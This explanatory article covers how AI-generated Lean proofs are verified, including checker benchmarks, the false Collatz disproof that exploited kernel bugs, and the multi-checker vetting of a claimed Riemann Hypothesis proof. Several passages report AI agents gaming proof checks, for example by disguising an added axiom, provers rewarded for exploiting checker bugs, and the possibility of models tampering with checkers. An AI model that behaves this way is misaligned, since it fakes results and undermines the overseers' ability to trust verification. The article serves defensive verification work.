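Models can still prove results that involve a lot of computation if they find a way for the kernel to check it. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured a limit on how many numbers of the form 2^k − k are needed to produce every possible remainder after division by n. One of the Claude models found that the limit fails for n = 550,172. According to a summary written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the proof shows that one remainder does not appear until at least k = 17,135,927, whereas Sun's conjecture required every remainder to have appeared before k reached 17,135,926. For this n, the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 29,400 steps, so the model did not have to test 17 million cases one by one. The proof cost $56 and uses only the permitted axioms.

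Checking for these three names is also more reliable than searching for forbidden ones. According to Axiom Math, the axioms produced by `native_decide` changed in Lean 4.29.0, so a script that looked only for the old names would miss the new ones. A list of permitted axioms needs no update. Axiom Math also warns against allowing every axiom whose name fits the new pattern, because a dishonest author could give a false axiom a matching name.

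### The case for a lighter check

A company that trains a prover may have to check thousands of candidate proofs at every training step. Axiom Math built its AXLE service for such work. AXLE's `verify_proof` tool compares the statement and checks the axioms but skips the replay, so it relies on every theorem in the compiled result having gone through the kernel in the normal way.

Xin and colleagues, most of whom work at Axiom Math, took 1,000 requests that the service had received and ran them through all three checkers. Each checker ran on the same type of machine, handled four requests at a time, and had ten minutes for each request.

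| Checker | Median time | Requests per second | Verdict within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 93.8% |

Over the whole set, `verify_proof` was about 16 times as fast as Comparator. At the median it was 99 times as fast, but some requests took it much longer than a second, which lowered the overall figure. A 16-fold speedup still saves a lot of time in a training run.

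The checkers rarely disagreed. Comparator reached a verdict on 938 requests and agreed with `verify_proof` on all of them. SafeVerify agreed on 992 of 999. In the other seven cases, SafeVerify rejected valid proofs that both other tools accepted, because Lean had given some private helper lemmas different internal names in the two compiled files.

The agreement with Comparator in all 938 cases is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it may appear. Skipping the replay is dangerous only if `verify_proof` accepts a false proof, and it accepted 58 of the 938 submissions. Both tools rejected the other 880, so those cases don't test for this danger. If one in twenty of the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts were false, a sample of 58 would still contain no false proof about 5% of the time. The requests that Comparator failed to finish hardly matter, since the published counts imply that `verify_proof`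 accepted at most one of them.

Axiom Math has an interest in the result. It built the tool and ran the comparison on an internal set of requests from its own traffic. It also uses AXLE for its own prover, which ranks first on Lean's public leaderboard with 264 solved problems. But that ranking does not depend on the shortcut, because Lean's developers check leaderboard submissions with Comparator.

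The tool's main limitation is that a sufficiently creative adversary can make an invalid proof appear valid. The company's documentation warns of this and recommends stricter tools for untrusted code. Xin and colleagues give an example from lean4checker's tests, a false proof that `verify_proof` accepts and a replay rejects, but they found no such proof among the real requests.

AI agents sometimes try to get around the checks. Xin and colleagues cite a benchmark by another company, Math Inc., in which two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, submitted files that compiled but relied on workarounds. One file disguised an added axiom so that a search of the source text for the word "axiom" would miss it. `verify_proof` rejects this pattern because it checks which axioms a proof uses. The case supports Axiom Math's view that a light check can catch a common kind of cheating, but it is also a reason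 to think agents might sometimes tamper with the rest of Lean.

Training increases that risk because rewarding a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for invalid proofs that the tool misses. This probably happened with DeepSeek's small prover. A sample of ordinary requests cannot show what a model would learn from such training.

The shortcut is reasonable for the many intermediate attempts in a proof search, where a false acceptance wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone. AXLE's free web page also makes it useful to someone who cannot install Lean and wants to test a single file that needs only Mathlib. Before anyone publishes a proof, pays a prize for it or counts it in a benchmark, a strict checker should examine it too. Only accepted proofs need this second check, so it need not be slow. Checking the 58 accepted proofs one at a time would take about an hour and a half at Comparator's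 median speed.

A report that AXLE accepted a proof should include the settings, because one option, `permitted_sorries`, lets the user name theorems that may remain unproved. `verify_proof` then ignores errors and forbidden axioms inside those theorems. The option is useful for work in progress, but a final result should not need it.

### How to check a downloaded Lean project

The following steps are for a project from a stranger or an AI system. They require a Linux machine and some experience with the command line.

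1. Download the project onto a virtual machine that contains nothing valuable. Do not build it or open it in Lean's editor yet, because either can run the author's code.

2. In a plain text editor, find the theorem that is supposed to support the announced claim. Read its statement, its assumptions and the project's own definitions. If the statement does not match the claim, there is no need to continue.

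3. Find the Lean version in `lean-toolchain` and the library versions in `lake-manifest.json`. Create a new project with the same versions, using the official copy of Mathlib and your own build configuration. The command `lake exe cache get` downloads a compiled Mathlib, which saves hours of building.

4. Write the theorem in `Challenge.lean` with `sorry` as its proof. Include any of the author's definitions that the statement needs and that you have read and accepted. Then copy in the author's proof files as the solution.

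5. Install Comparator, its sandbox and export tools, and nanoda. Enter the theorem's name in the configuration, allow only the three standard axioms and set `enable_nanoda` to `true`. Run Comparator as an ordinary user with the full command from its documentation, which includes protection against a known weakness in the sandbox.

6. If Comparator rejects the project, look at the reason. A different statement or a `sorry` means that the author has not proved the theorem you asked for. An axiom from `native_decide` means that the proof also relies on the compiler. If the check ran out of time or memory, the result is inconclusive, and a larger machine may settle it.

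For a project by someone you trust, a shorter check is usually enough. You can build the file that contains the theorem with `lake build +Module`, replacing `Module` with the file's module name, since a plain `lake build` may skip it. You can then add `#print axioms` and the theorem's name after the theorem. The resulting list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones, and an error that the theorem does not exist counts as a failure. The last step is to run lean4checker with the option `--fresh`, which also re-checks the imported libraries. Lean has included this tool under the name `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0.

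## The false Collatz disproof that Lean accepted

Even the strictest procedure in Lean's manual relies on a kernel for the final check, so a soundness bug in the kernel can make all the earlier precautions useless. In July 2026 somebody demonstrated this publicly by getting Lean to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that contained a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to its theorem, some positive whole number never reaches 1. The project contained no `sorry` and added no axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda.

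Kumar knew the proof was false. He is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker with its own proof of correctness. A September 2026 post on LessWrong, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, reports that he used the bug "cheekily" when he launched his company, which relies on Candle. It also says that anyone who reviewed the project, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. In Lean, `False` is a statement that has no valid proof, and every other statement follows from it. Someone could therefore have used the same defect to "prove" the Collatz conjecture or the Riemann Hypothesis. Gopinathan's version was more useful to Lean's developers because it isolated the defect from the Collatz argument.

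De Moura wrote a postmortem of the case, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the forum Tildes. The developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out with it the same day.

### The check that the kernel skipped

The bug concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build an object. The natural numbers, for example, are built from zero and the successor operation. A definition is nested if it uses the new type inside another type, as when a family tree is defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel has to check such definitions carefully, because a badly formed one can introduce a contradiction without adding any axiom.

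According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the kernel did not type-check every part of some nested definitions. The fix makes it check the parts it had skipped. De Moura calls this an implementation bug, meaning that the rules of Lean's logic were sound but the program failed to enforce one of them.

An honest author would not have run into this defect, because the elaborator performs the check that the kernel skipped and rejects such definitions in ordinary source code. Only a file containing code that bypasses the elaborator could reach the defect, so years of normal use gave little evidence of whether it existed.

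The axiom list showed nothing unusual, because the contradiction did not come from an axiom. Replaying the proof uses the same kernel, so Comparator could also accept a false proof of this kind unless the user had enabled nanoda.

nanoda doesn't have this bug. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated check was missing from the older version, and the false proof took advantage of both gaps. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's defect, and its developer had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. A user with the newest nanoda should therefore have seen a rejection on the day Kumar published his project.

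### What a second checker is worth

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rates. If the two checkers make their mistakes independently, both accept the same bad proof one time in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This is why a second checker looks attractive. The calculation may even overstate the risk from honest mistakes, because people who make them aren't trying to exploit a flaw in the checker.

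But a one-in-a-million chance matters for a system that makes many attempts. With a million bad proofs, the chance that at least one passes both checkers is about 63%. If every proof in a training run like DeepSeek's were bad, 123 rounds of 8,192 proofs would produce a million.

A system that searches for whatever passes can do much better than this. It might need about a thousand attempts to find a bug in one checker and another thousand to find a bug in the other. If it can use both bugs in one proof, it needs about two thousand attempts in total, because the work for the two checkers adds up instead of multiplying. Not every pair of bugs can be combined like this, but the two in the Collatz case could. Lean attributes this to the nature of the kernel's bug, which left room for a proof to also exploit an unrelated bug in another checker.

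Even without an attacker, two checkers may not be independent, because checkers share code and ideas. lean4lean had the same defect as Lean's kernel because its programmer had ported the treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Someone who saw Lean and lean4lean agree would have learned almost nothing about this part of the proof.

Even a checker written from scratch has to follow some description of Lean's rules, and the main description is the official kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion of the site that tests Lean checkers, acknowledged in January that there was "not much more to rely on for a specification". At the time, nanoda accepted a certain kind of oddly labelled theorem that the official kernel rejected. Nobody could prove anything false this way, but Breitner thought it best for checkers to agree, and nanoda's developer, Chris Bailey, added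 the missing check. This was sensible for compatibility, but if developers settle every disagreement by copying the official kernel, they may also copy its mistakes.

A second checker is still most useful when it disagrees with the first. Breitner reported in February that writing tests for Lean's Kernel Arena had already uncovered faults in both external checkers, which their developers then fixed. The site listed five checkers then and 36 by late November 2026, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. It ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs. The lowest-ranked checker, written in Fortran, accepted six.

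Several of the 36 entries are versions of the same program, so the entries are not all independent. For example, kefir and kefir-wasm share one revision of the source code. A perfect score also covers only the defects that somebody has thought to test for. Before July 2026, the official kernel would have earned a perfect score on a test suite that lacked the Collatz trick.

### How two defects ended up in one proof

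Oddly, a single file combined a previously unreported defect in Lean's kernel with one in nanoda that its developer had only just fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model he used had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, so several people found them at about the same time.

If the model learned of nanoda's bug from the public report, users are most at risk when they have not yet upgraded after a developer announces a defect. If it found both defects by itself, upgrading promptly is not enough, because the next false proof may exploit two defects that no developer knows about.

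A complete log of the model's tool calls could settle part of this. A report only a week or so old is unlikely to have been in the model's training data, so the model would probably have had to look it up while working, and the log would show whether it did.

Breitner's explanation fits other events that year. Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant. Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix it on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his project. These cases show that models could help people find defects in proof checkers without first reading a report of the same defect, though they don't show how the Collatz project came about.

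### Other soundness bugs of 2026

Hulin's bug could also make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but it was less serious than the one in Kumar's project. It worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator, which runs its kernel check in a separate process.

The Collatz bug led to a closer look at the rest of the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI assisted with a later audit. Lean (2026) lists twelve kernel-related changes in its notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. A sixth fixes a possible soundness bug, and the other six tighten checks or correct faults that nobody knows how to exploit.

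Two of the five soundness bugs, the Collatz bug and one with a higher number, could defeat Comparator when it ran without nanoda. The second was probably still present in version 4.32.2, so someone who upgraded on 28 July may still have been running a kernel that could accept a false proof.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a false proof that relied on a mismatch between Lean's compiled code and the definition it was meant to follow. The company had found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. The error was not in the kernel, and the proof's axiom list included the extra axiom that `native_decide` adds, so a checker that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

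| Defect | AI assistance | Could it get past Comparator without nanoda? | First fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bug found by Hulin | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 4.32.1 (22 July) |
| Kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof | A model that the extracts don't name | Yes | 4.32.2 (28 July) |
| Later kernel bug that also survives export | The release notes don't specify | Yes | 4.33.0 (10 August) |
| Mismatch between compiled code and definition | GPT-5.6 | Not if only the standard axioms are permitted | 4.34.0-rc1 |

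A run of discoveries like this can mean that a program is getting safer. Every bug in the table existed before anyone reported it, and each repair removed a way to prove something false. It would be more worrying if the fixes had taken months. But we can't tell from the number of bugs found how many are left.

It is also unclear how OpenAI found the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers. Max, who co-wrote the LessWrong post, wonders whether OpenAI found all of them on purpose or discovered some when models in training used them to earn rewards. He offers no evidence for the second possibility. If it is true, training rewarded these models for exploiting Lean, as probably happened with DeepSeek's small prover.

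### More kernels or a smaller one

De Moura responds to the Collatz case by calling for more kernels. In the extracts that skybrian posted, he argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and adds that users need current versions of both. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has promised to pay for more independent checkers, more testing and further hardening of the existing checkers.

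This approach lets Lean's users carry on as before. Each additional checker also makes a false proof harder to build, even if the checkers' errors are not fully independent, because the proof has to get past one more program. But the approach does little to address why the official kernel needs so many checks.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, raised that question within days on his blog, Machine Logic. His post *Why is it all in the kernel?* begins with the mock news that Kumar has refuted the Collatz conjecture, then reveals that the proof exploited a bug. Paulson writes that he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He thinks that systems like Lean and Rocq build too much into the kernel, the one program that everybody has to trust.

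HOL Light, by contrast, has a much smaller kernel with almost no built-in support for recursion or inductive definitions. When a user defines a new kind of data, ordinary code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler objects and proves the properties it should have. If this code contains a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the kernel checks whether an inductive definition is acceptable, so a mistake in that check can lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

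Readers who discussed Paulson's post on Hacker News gave several reasons for Lean's design. Lean and Rocq keep proof objects, which would become enormous if they spelled out every step of every calculation. Their kernels can instead evaluate recursive functions directly, which keeps proofs short. Many users also want a proof to contain a program they can run. One reader quoted Paulson's remark that only systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel". The reader took this to mean that keeping proof objects at least encourages designers to put more logic in the kernel, which makes bugs more likely.

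Another reader objected that every proof assistant has to do this work somewhere, whether or not its designers call that part a kernel. This is true, but it misses Paulson's point that in HOL Light, the code outside the kernel can fail without turning a false statement into a theorem.

The Collatz bug supports Paulson's argument, because it was in the kind of rule that HOL Light leaves out. The LessWrong post, written by people who do not oppose Lean, also calls inductive types a weak spot. It notes that lean4lean's developers are trying to prove their checker correct and that inductive types are one of the last parts they have yet to formalize. But all of Mathlib depends on Lean's present rules, so a smaller kernel would be much easier to build for a new system than for Lean.

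Breitner is working on an option in between, lean-inductive-models, which translates Lean's inductive types into simpler definitions after Lean has accepted them, so that a checker for a simpler logic can examine the result. Users would write Lean as they do now, but someone who distrusts the official kernel's treatment of inductive types would no longer have to rely on it. The Arena lists a checker called ind-models, which appears to be part of the same project. It rejected all 97 invalid proofs and took only slightly longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib. If it proves reliable, it would answer much of Paulson's objection and give de Moura another checker that differs from the official kernel where the danger is greatest.

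### Can reviewers still catch a false proof?

Paulson argued in 2022 that no kernel will satisfy a real sceptic, because even an independent checker "is still a great heap of computer code". He wanted proofs that people can read, with the intermediate claims written out. A reader can then notice when an argument takes an unexpected turn, and the turn may also reveal a wrong definition.

Kumar's project supports this too, since reviewers recognised the cheating even though two checkers had accepted the proof. But this cheating was much easier to spot than most, because a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts suspicion at once. Readers can also start by asking which number fails to reach 1, although a valid proof might show that such a number exists without giving it. An obscure lemma proved by the same method would have attracted much less attention.

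*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its two authors on how long this advantage will last. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-generated proof of an important result that passes Comparator and takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. The flaw could be in Lean or in the formal statement. He expects this because AI companies train models on Lean proofs, and such training regularly produces models that cheat.

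Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools professionally, agrees that models will cheat but expects reviewers to catch them in time. Comparator's export can't run code, so people can safely load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. For example, Lean reports an error when someone writes the suspicious definition from the Collatz project as ordinary source code. A program could try this on every definition in a proof. Thomas thinks it is much harder to get a false proof past many different tests than past one kernel.

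This gives better independence than a second kernel modelled on the first, because the elaborator and the kernel check a definition in different ways. The source-code test would have caught the Collatz proof even if nobody had known about the bug. The test is weaker for large proofs. Thomas worries about a small trick inside a huge proof, and language models can easily write more Lean than anybody will read.

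### Which results to check again

After a soundness fix, a record that Lean accepted a proof should include the Lean version. If the record says that a user checked the proof on 27 July with Lean 4.32.1, readers can tell that the kernel had the Collatz bug. The record should also give the exact version of any independent checker. Without it, readers can't tell whether the user ran nanoda from before or after its repair. If the user ran Comparator, the record should state whether nanoda was enabled.

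Rebuilding the project unchanged only repeats the original check, because its `lean-toolchain` file selects the author's version of Lean, including any bugs in it. One solution is to move the project to a patch release, such as from 4.32.1 to 4.32.2, which should require few or no changes. For older projects, it may be easier to export the finished proof with the original version and run a current checker on the export than to repair source code that no longer compiles with a newer Mathlib. Lean adopted a new export format around the beginning of 2026, so earlier exports may have to be redone.

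Rechecking a proof rarely takes long enough to justify skipping it. On the Arena, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, nanoda took 16 minutes, and the fastest checker, nano-lean, took 63 seconds. Most projects are far smaller than Mathlib. These times are calculated from the number of instructions each program executes, so a real computer may take more or less time.

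Proofs from strangers and AI systems are the sensible ones to recheck first. The Collatz bug required code that bypassed the elaborator, so a mathematician is very unlikely to have used it by accident. A company that rewards a model for accepted proofs has a stronger reason to recheck old results, because its model had an incentive to find the bug. It should also remove any false proofs from the data used for further training.

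If a new version rejects an old proof, the theorem may still be true. On the Arena, lean4lean wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs. The next step is to find out whether the soundness fix or some other difference between the checkers caused the rejection. Until then, the result should count as unverified.

Updating a checker has its own risk. One Hacker News reader was uneasy about a service that follows nanoda's changes daily, because a model might tamper with the checker's distribution to get a proof accepted, instead of searching for a soundness bug. Anyone re-checking an important result can reduce this risk by choosing a specific released version, confirming that it contains the fix, and recording the hash of the program that ran.

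## The checking of the Riemann Hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026, less than four months after the false Collatz disproof, the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. He posted a four-page note on his website and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. He did not publish a conventional paper.

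In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments. Reading all 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, stood to gain from the announcement, because it had made its stock market debut the day before and a famous theorem is good publicity for Claude. Mint (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it so close to the listing. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Alpöge called the timing "horrible". He rejects the cynical explanation for it. Outsiders can verify the proof even though they have no way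 to verify his motives.

### An account that nobody had to believe

Alpöge dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. He writes that the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians have used to prove a version of the Riemann Hypothesis for curves over finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). The method puts an upper limit on the number of points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but vanishes m times at each point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most D/m points.

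Vanishing several times at a point has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The people who checked the proof would have obtained the same results if Alpöge had worked alone or if his dates were wrong. They also didn't have to take his word that Lean had accepted the files. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the files by 21 November without finding an error.

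That day the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement that expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports Mathlib, endorsed it. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* lists the four things the communities had checked: the wording of the problem, whether the code compiled, whether the theorem was the intended one, and whether the proof was valid.

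These points closely follow the questions Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog on 12 November for any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarizes them as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

### What the theorem states

Alpöge's archive has five main theorems. The first is the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it. David Loeffler, who had rejected Logan's project in 2025, described Mathlib's version with Michael Stoll in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before Alpöge's release. Apart from line breaks, the definition is:

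```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are the well-understood exceptions. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

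Members of the community read the Mathlib definitions and found that they express the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib also contains a proof that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, so the function can't be a stub like the one in González's project.

A further test avoids the zeta function altogether. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when the following inequality holds for every whole number n above 5,040:

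σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, log is the natural logarithm, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.5772. The inequality narrowly fails at n = 5,040, where the left side is 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237. It holds at n = 10,080, where the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,878.

Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean formalization to prove Robin's inequality, which a reader can understand without knowing complex analysis. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function had a serious mistake, this derivation would probably have failed.

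The other four main theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes leave remainder 3 after division by 4. The theorems cover every Dirichlet L-function, but mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for much broader families. An announcement that Alpöge had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis would therefore be an overclaim unless it specified Dirichlet L-functions.

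Lean's Comparator confirmed that the archive proves these five statements and not altered versions of them. A comparison function in con-leche, a separate proof checker, confirmed the same, according to a Japanese report, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

### Building 175,187 files

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks and updated it as they finished. He compiled all 175,187 files without an error. The Mathlib files that the proof uses were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had tampered with a definition in a local copy.

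The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs don't use `sorry` or `native_decide`, or assume the hypothesis as an axiom. Volunteers also searched the source for `sorry`, new axioms and code that bypasses the kernel, and found none.

After the first day, the checkers built the archive on an isolated machine without network access. The resulting export, roughly 61.5 billion bytes long, was byte-for-byte identical to the original. One module compiled slightly differently between builds, but this did not change the exported proof.

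The matching exports are strong evidence that the export comes from the published source. Its origin matters for deciding whether Alpöge's files contain the proof, but not for whether the theorem is true.

### Why the checkers used an inert export

Nobody could read 17 million lines to make sure that none interfered with the check, so the communities ran their checkers on what they called an inert export, which holds the proof as plain data. The export is 61.5 gigabytes, about ten times the size of the Mathlib export on Lean's Kernel Arena.

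An export doesn't protect against a bug in the kernel. This mattered in practice because some of Alpöge's files use tactics that skip the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. There can be good reasons to skip them, such as speed, but the Collatz disproof skipped them too. Where Alpöge's proof skips them, only the kernel can catch a bad definition, so it was sensible to use several kernels.

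| Checker | Language | What it checked | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Each module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Full export | Still running |
| nanoda | Rust | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | Lean | Full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Rust | Full export | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Lean | Each module | Accepted all 175,187 |

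lean4lean at first gave no verdict on five modules, because it reached its limit on the number of computation steps. Sutherland raised the limit and ran those five again, and lean4lean accepted them. This did not weaken the check. A higher limit gives the checker more time to reach a verdict but doesn't change the rules by which it accepts or rejects a proof.

The table's times for con-leche and nanoda on Alpöge's proof probably differ because of the computers used, or because of how well each program divided the work between processors. They do not show that con-leche checked the proof less thoroughly. On Mathlib, Lean's Arena lists almost the same processor time for both, 17 minutes for con-leche and 16 for nanoda.

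Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is true of unrelated programs, but lean4lean shared the official kernel's defect in July. con-leche and con-ron also seem to be related, since they declined exactly the same nine tests on the Arena. The number of independent checks on Alpöge's proof is therefore smaller than the number of checkers.

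### Checkers that come with a correctness proof

Both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted the false Collatz disproof. A sceptic could reasonably worry that Alpöge's proof exploited some other bug, since AI models had helped people find several in 2026. The exploit might take up only a few of the 17 million lines.

con-leche and con-ron are the best answer to this worry. According to the joint statement, each has a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. As with the verified SAT checker for the Pythagorean triples, the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the proof or on the ingenuity of whoever wrote it.

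Press reports sometimes extend this guarantee too far. ENTER.CO attributes it to nanoda as well as con-leche, but Mint and Maier attribute it only to con-leche and con-ron. nanoda can't have had such a guarantee in July, when it accepted a false theorem. The guarantee covers lean4lean only partly, because *Lean4Lean* proves only parts of that checker correct. That work had already exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

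A correctness proof for a checker proves a formal statement, and somebody still has to read that statement. The statement must define what an incorrect proof is. If the definition left out one of Lean's rules, the checker could accept a bad proof even if the correctness theorem were true.

Somebody also has to check the correctness proof, and using Lean for this looks circular. A bug in Lean's kernel could have let through a faulty correctness proof, in which case con-leche might have a bug too. To guard against this, other programs can check the proof as well. The Arena includes a large valid test called con-leche, which is probably an export of the checker together with its correctness proof. The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche itself all accept it. They could all be wrong only if the correctness proof happened to trigger a fault in each of them.

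If Lean's logic is consistent, it also cannot prove that a checker for all of Lean accepts only true theorems. Such a proof would show that the logic is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent logic as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency. A correctness proof in Lean must therefore either use an assumption from outside Lean's logic or apply to a checker that accepts only part of that logic.

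Logicians know roughly how strong the outside assumption has to be. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent with the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite numbers. Set theorists have studied such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, but nobody can prove them consistent from ordinary set theory alone.

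Finally, a correctness proof is about a program's source code, but a computer runs the compiled version. con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and the agent that attacked lean-zip had found a defect in the runtime. con-ron depends on Rust's compiler, and its correctness proof has to be about the Rust code itself, not just a simplified model of it. Both accepted Alpöge's proof, so a fault in one compiler would not by itself explain the result.

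On the Arena, con-leche and con-ron each rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined the other three. Each accepted 144 of the 150 valid proofs and declined the other six. Declining a proof is safe because it never certifies anything false. Neither program declined Alpöge's proof.

### The runs that had not finished

Sutherland's record, updated on the afternoon of 22 November, still listed some checks as running. Neither Lean's official kernel nor a variant called "paranoid" had finished checking the full export. Comparator had matched the statements but had not finished its own kernel checks on the main proof. But it had completed a full run on the theorem that combines Alpöge's proof with Robin's inequality. Such a run would normally have to replay Alpöge's proof too, so it presumably used different settings.

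The delay isn't suspicious, given the size of the proof. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time for Mathlib, so an export ten times as large might take about six hours. But Alpöge's proof may be harder to check per gigabyte. nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 threads, or up to 37 hours of processor time. The official kernel takes about twice as long as nanoda on Mathlib, so it might need up to three days to check this proof on a single thread.

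The communities had declared full confidence before the official kernel had read the whole export. This was reasonable because the kernel had already accepted every module separately. Checking the export avoids relying on the compiled module files, which Lean loads without fully checking their structure, but nanoda and con-leche had already read the export. The remaining runs could still reveal a disagreement between the official kernel and the others. Buzzard said he was waiting for the Comparator run, a check that Lean's manual recommends for such cases.

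Maier reports that the volunteers had trouble with the tools, not the mathematics. For example, some checkers that come with a newer version of Lean could not read the older export. No checker had rejected the proof. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

### The 250,000 pages

Many reports included a page count that nobody could check. According to Maier, Alpöge writes in his note that he and Claude also drafted a version of the proof in ordinary prose, which ran past 250,000 pages, and that he chose not to publish it. Reports soon applied the figure to other things. Mint reports that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, without mentioning a draft. HeadTopics' *Levent Alpöge afirma haber probado la Hipótesis de Riemann con IA* describes a Lean verification of more than 250,000 pages.

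That last version is wrong, because the 250,000 pages refer to the prose draft, not the Lean code. Anyone can count the lines of code. Sutherland's record lists 17,374,215, which would fill almost 350,000 pages at 50 lines a page. Outsiders haven't seen the prose draft, so they can't tell whether its page figure is a count, an estimate or a joke. The figure still shaped how people saw the result. Thomas Bloom remarked that the length surprised him more than the claim.

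Alpöge's account of Claude's role is just as hard to check. It may well be accurate, but it comes from an employee of the company that sells Claude. As menow.fr points out, the released documents don't explain how the public could reproduce the discovery with a Claude subscription. Lean can confirm that the theorem is true, but not how much of the proof Claude found by itself. Showing Claude's mathematical ability from this case would take other evidence, such as complete logs of the work.

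### A proof that nobody understands yet

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Even Alpöge can't yet explain the whole argument. A proof can pass the checks without anyone understanding it, because a kernel verifies that each step is valid but doesn't explain the step's purpose.

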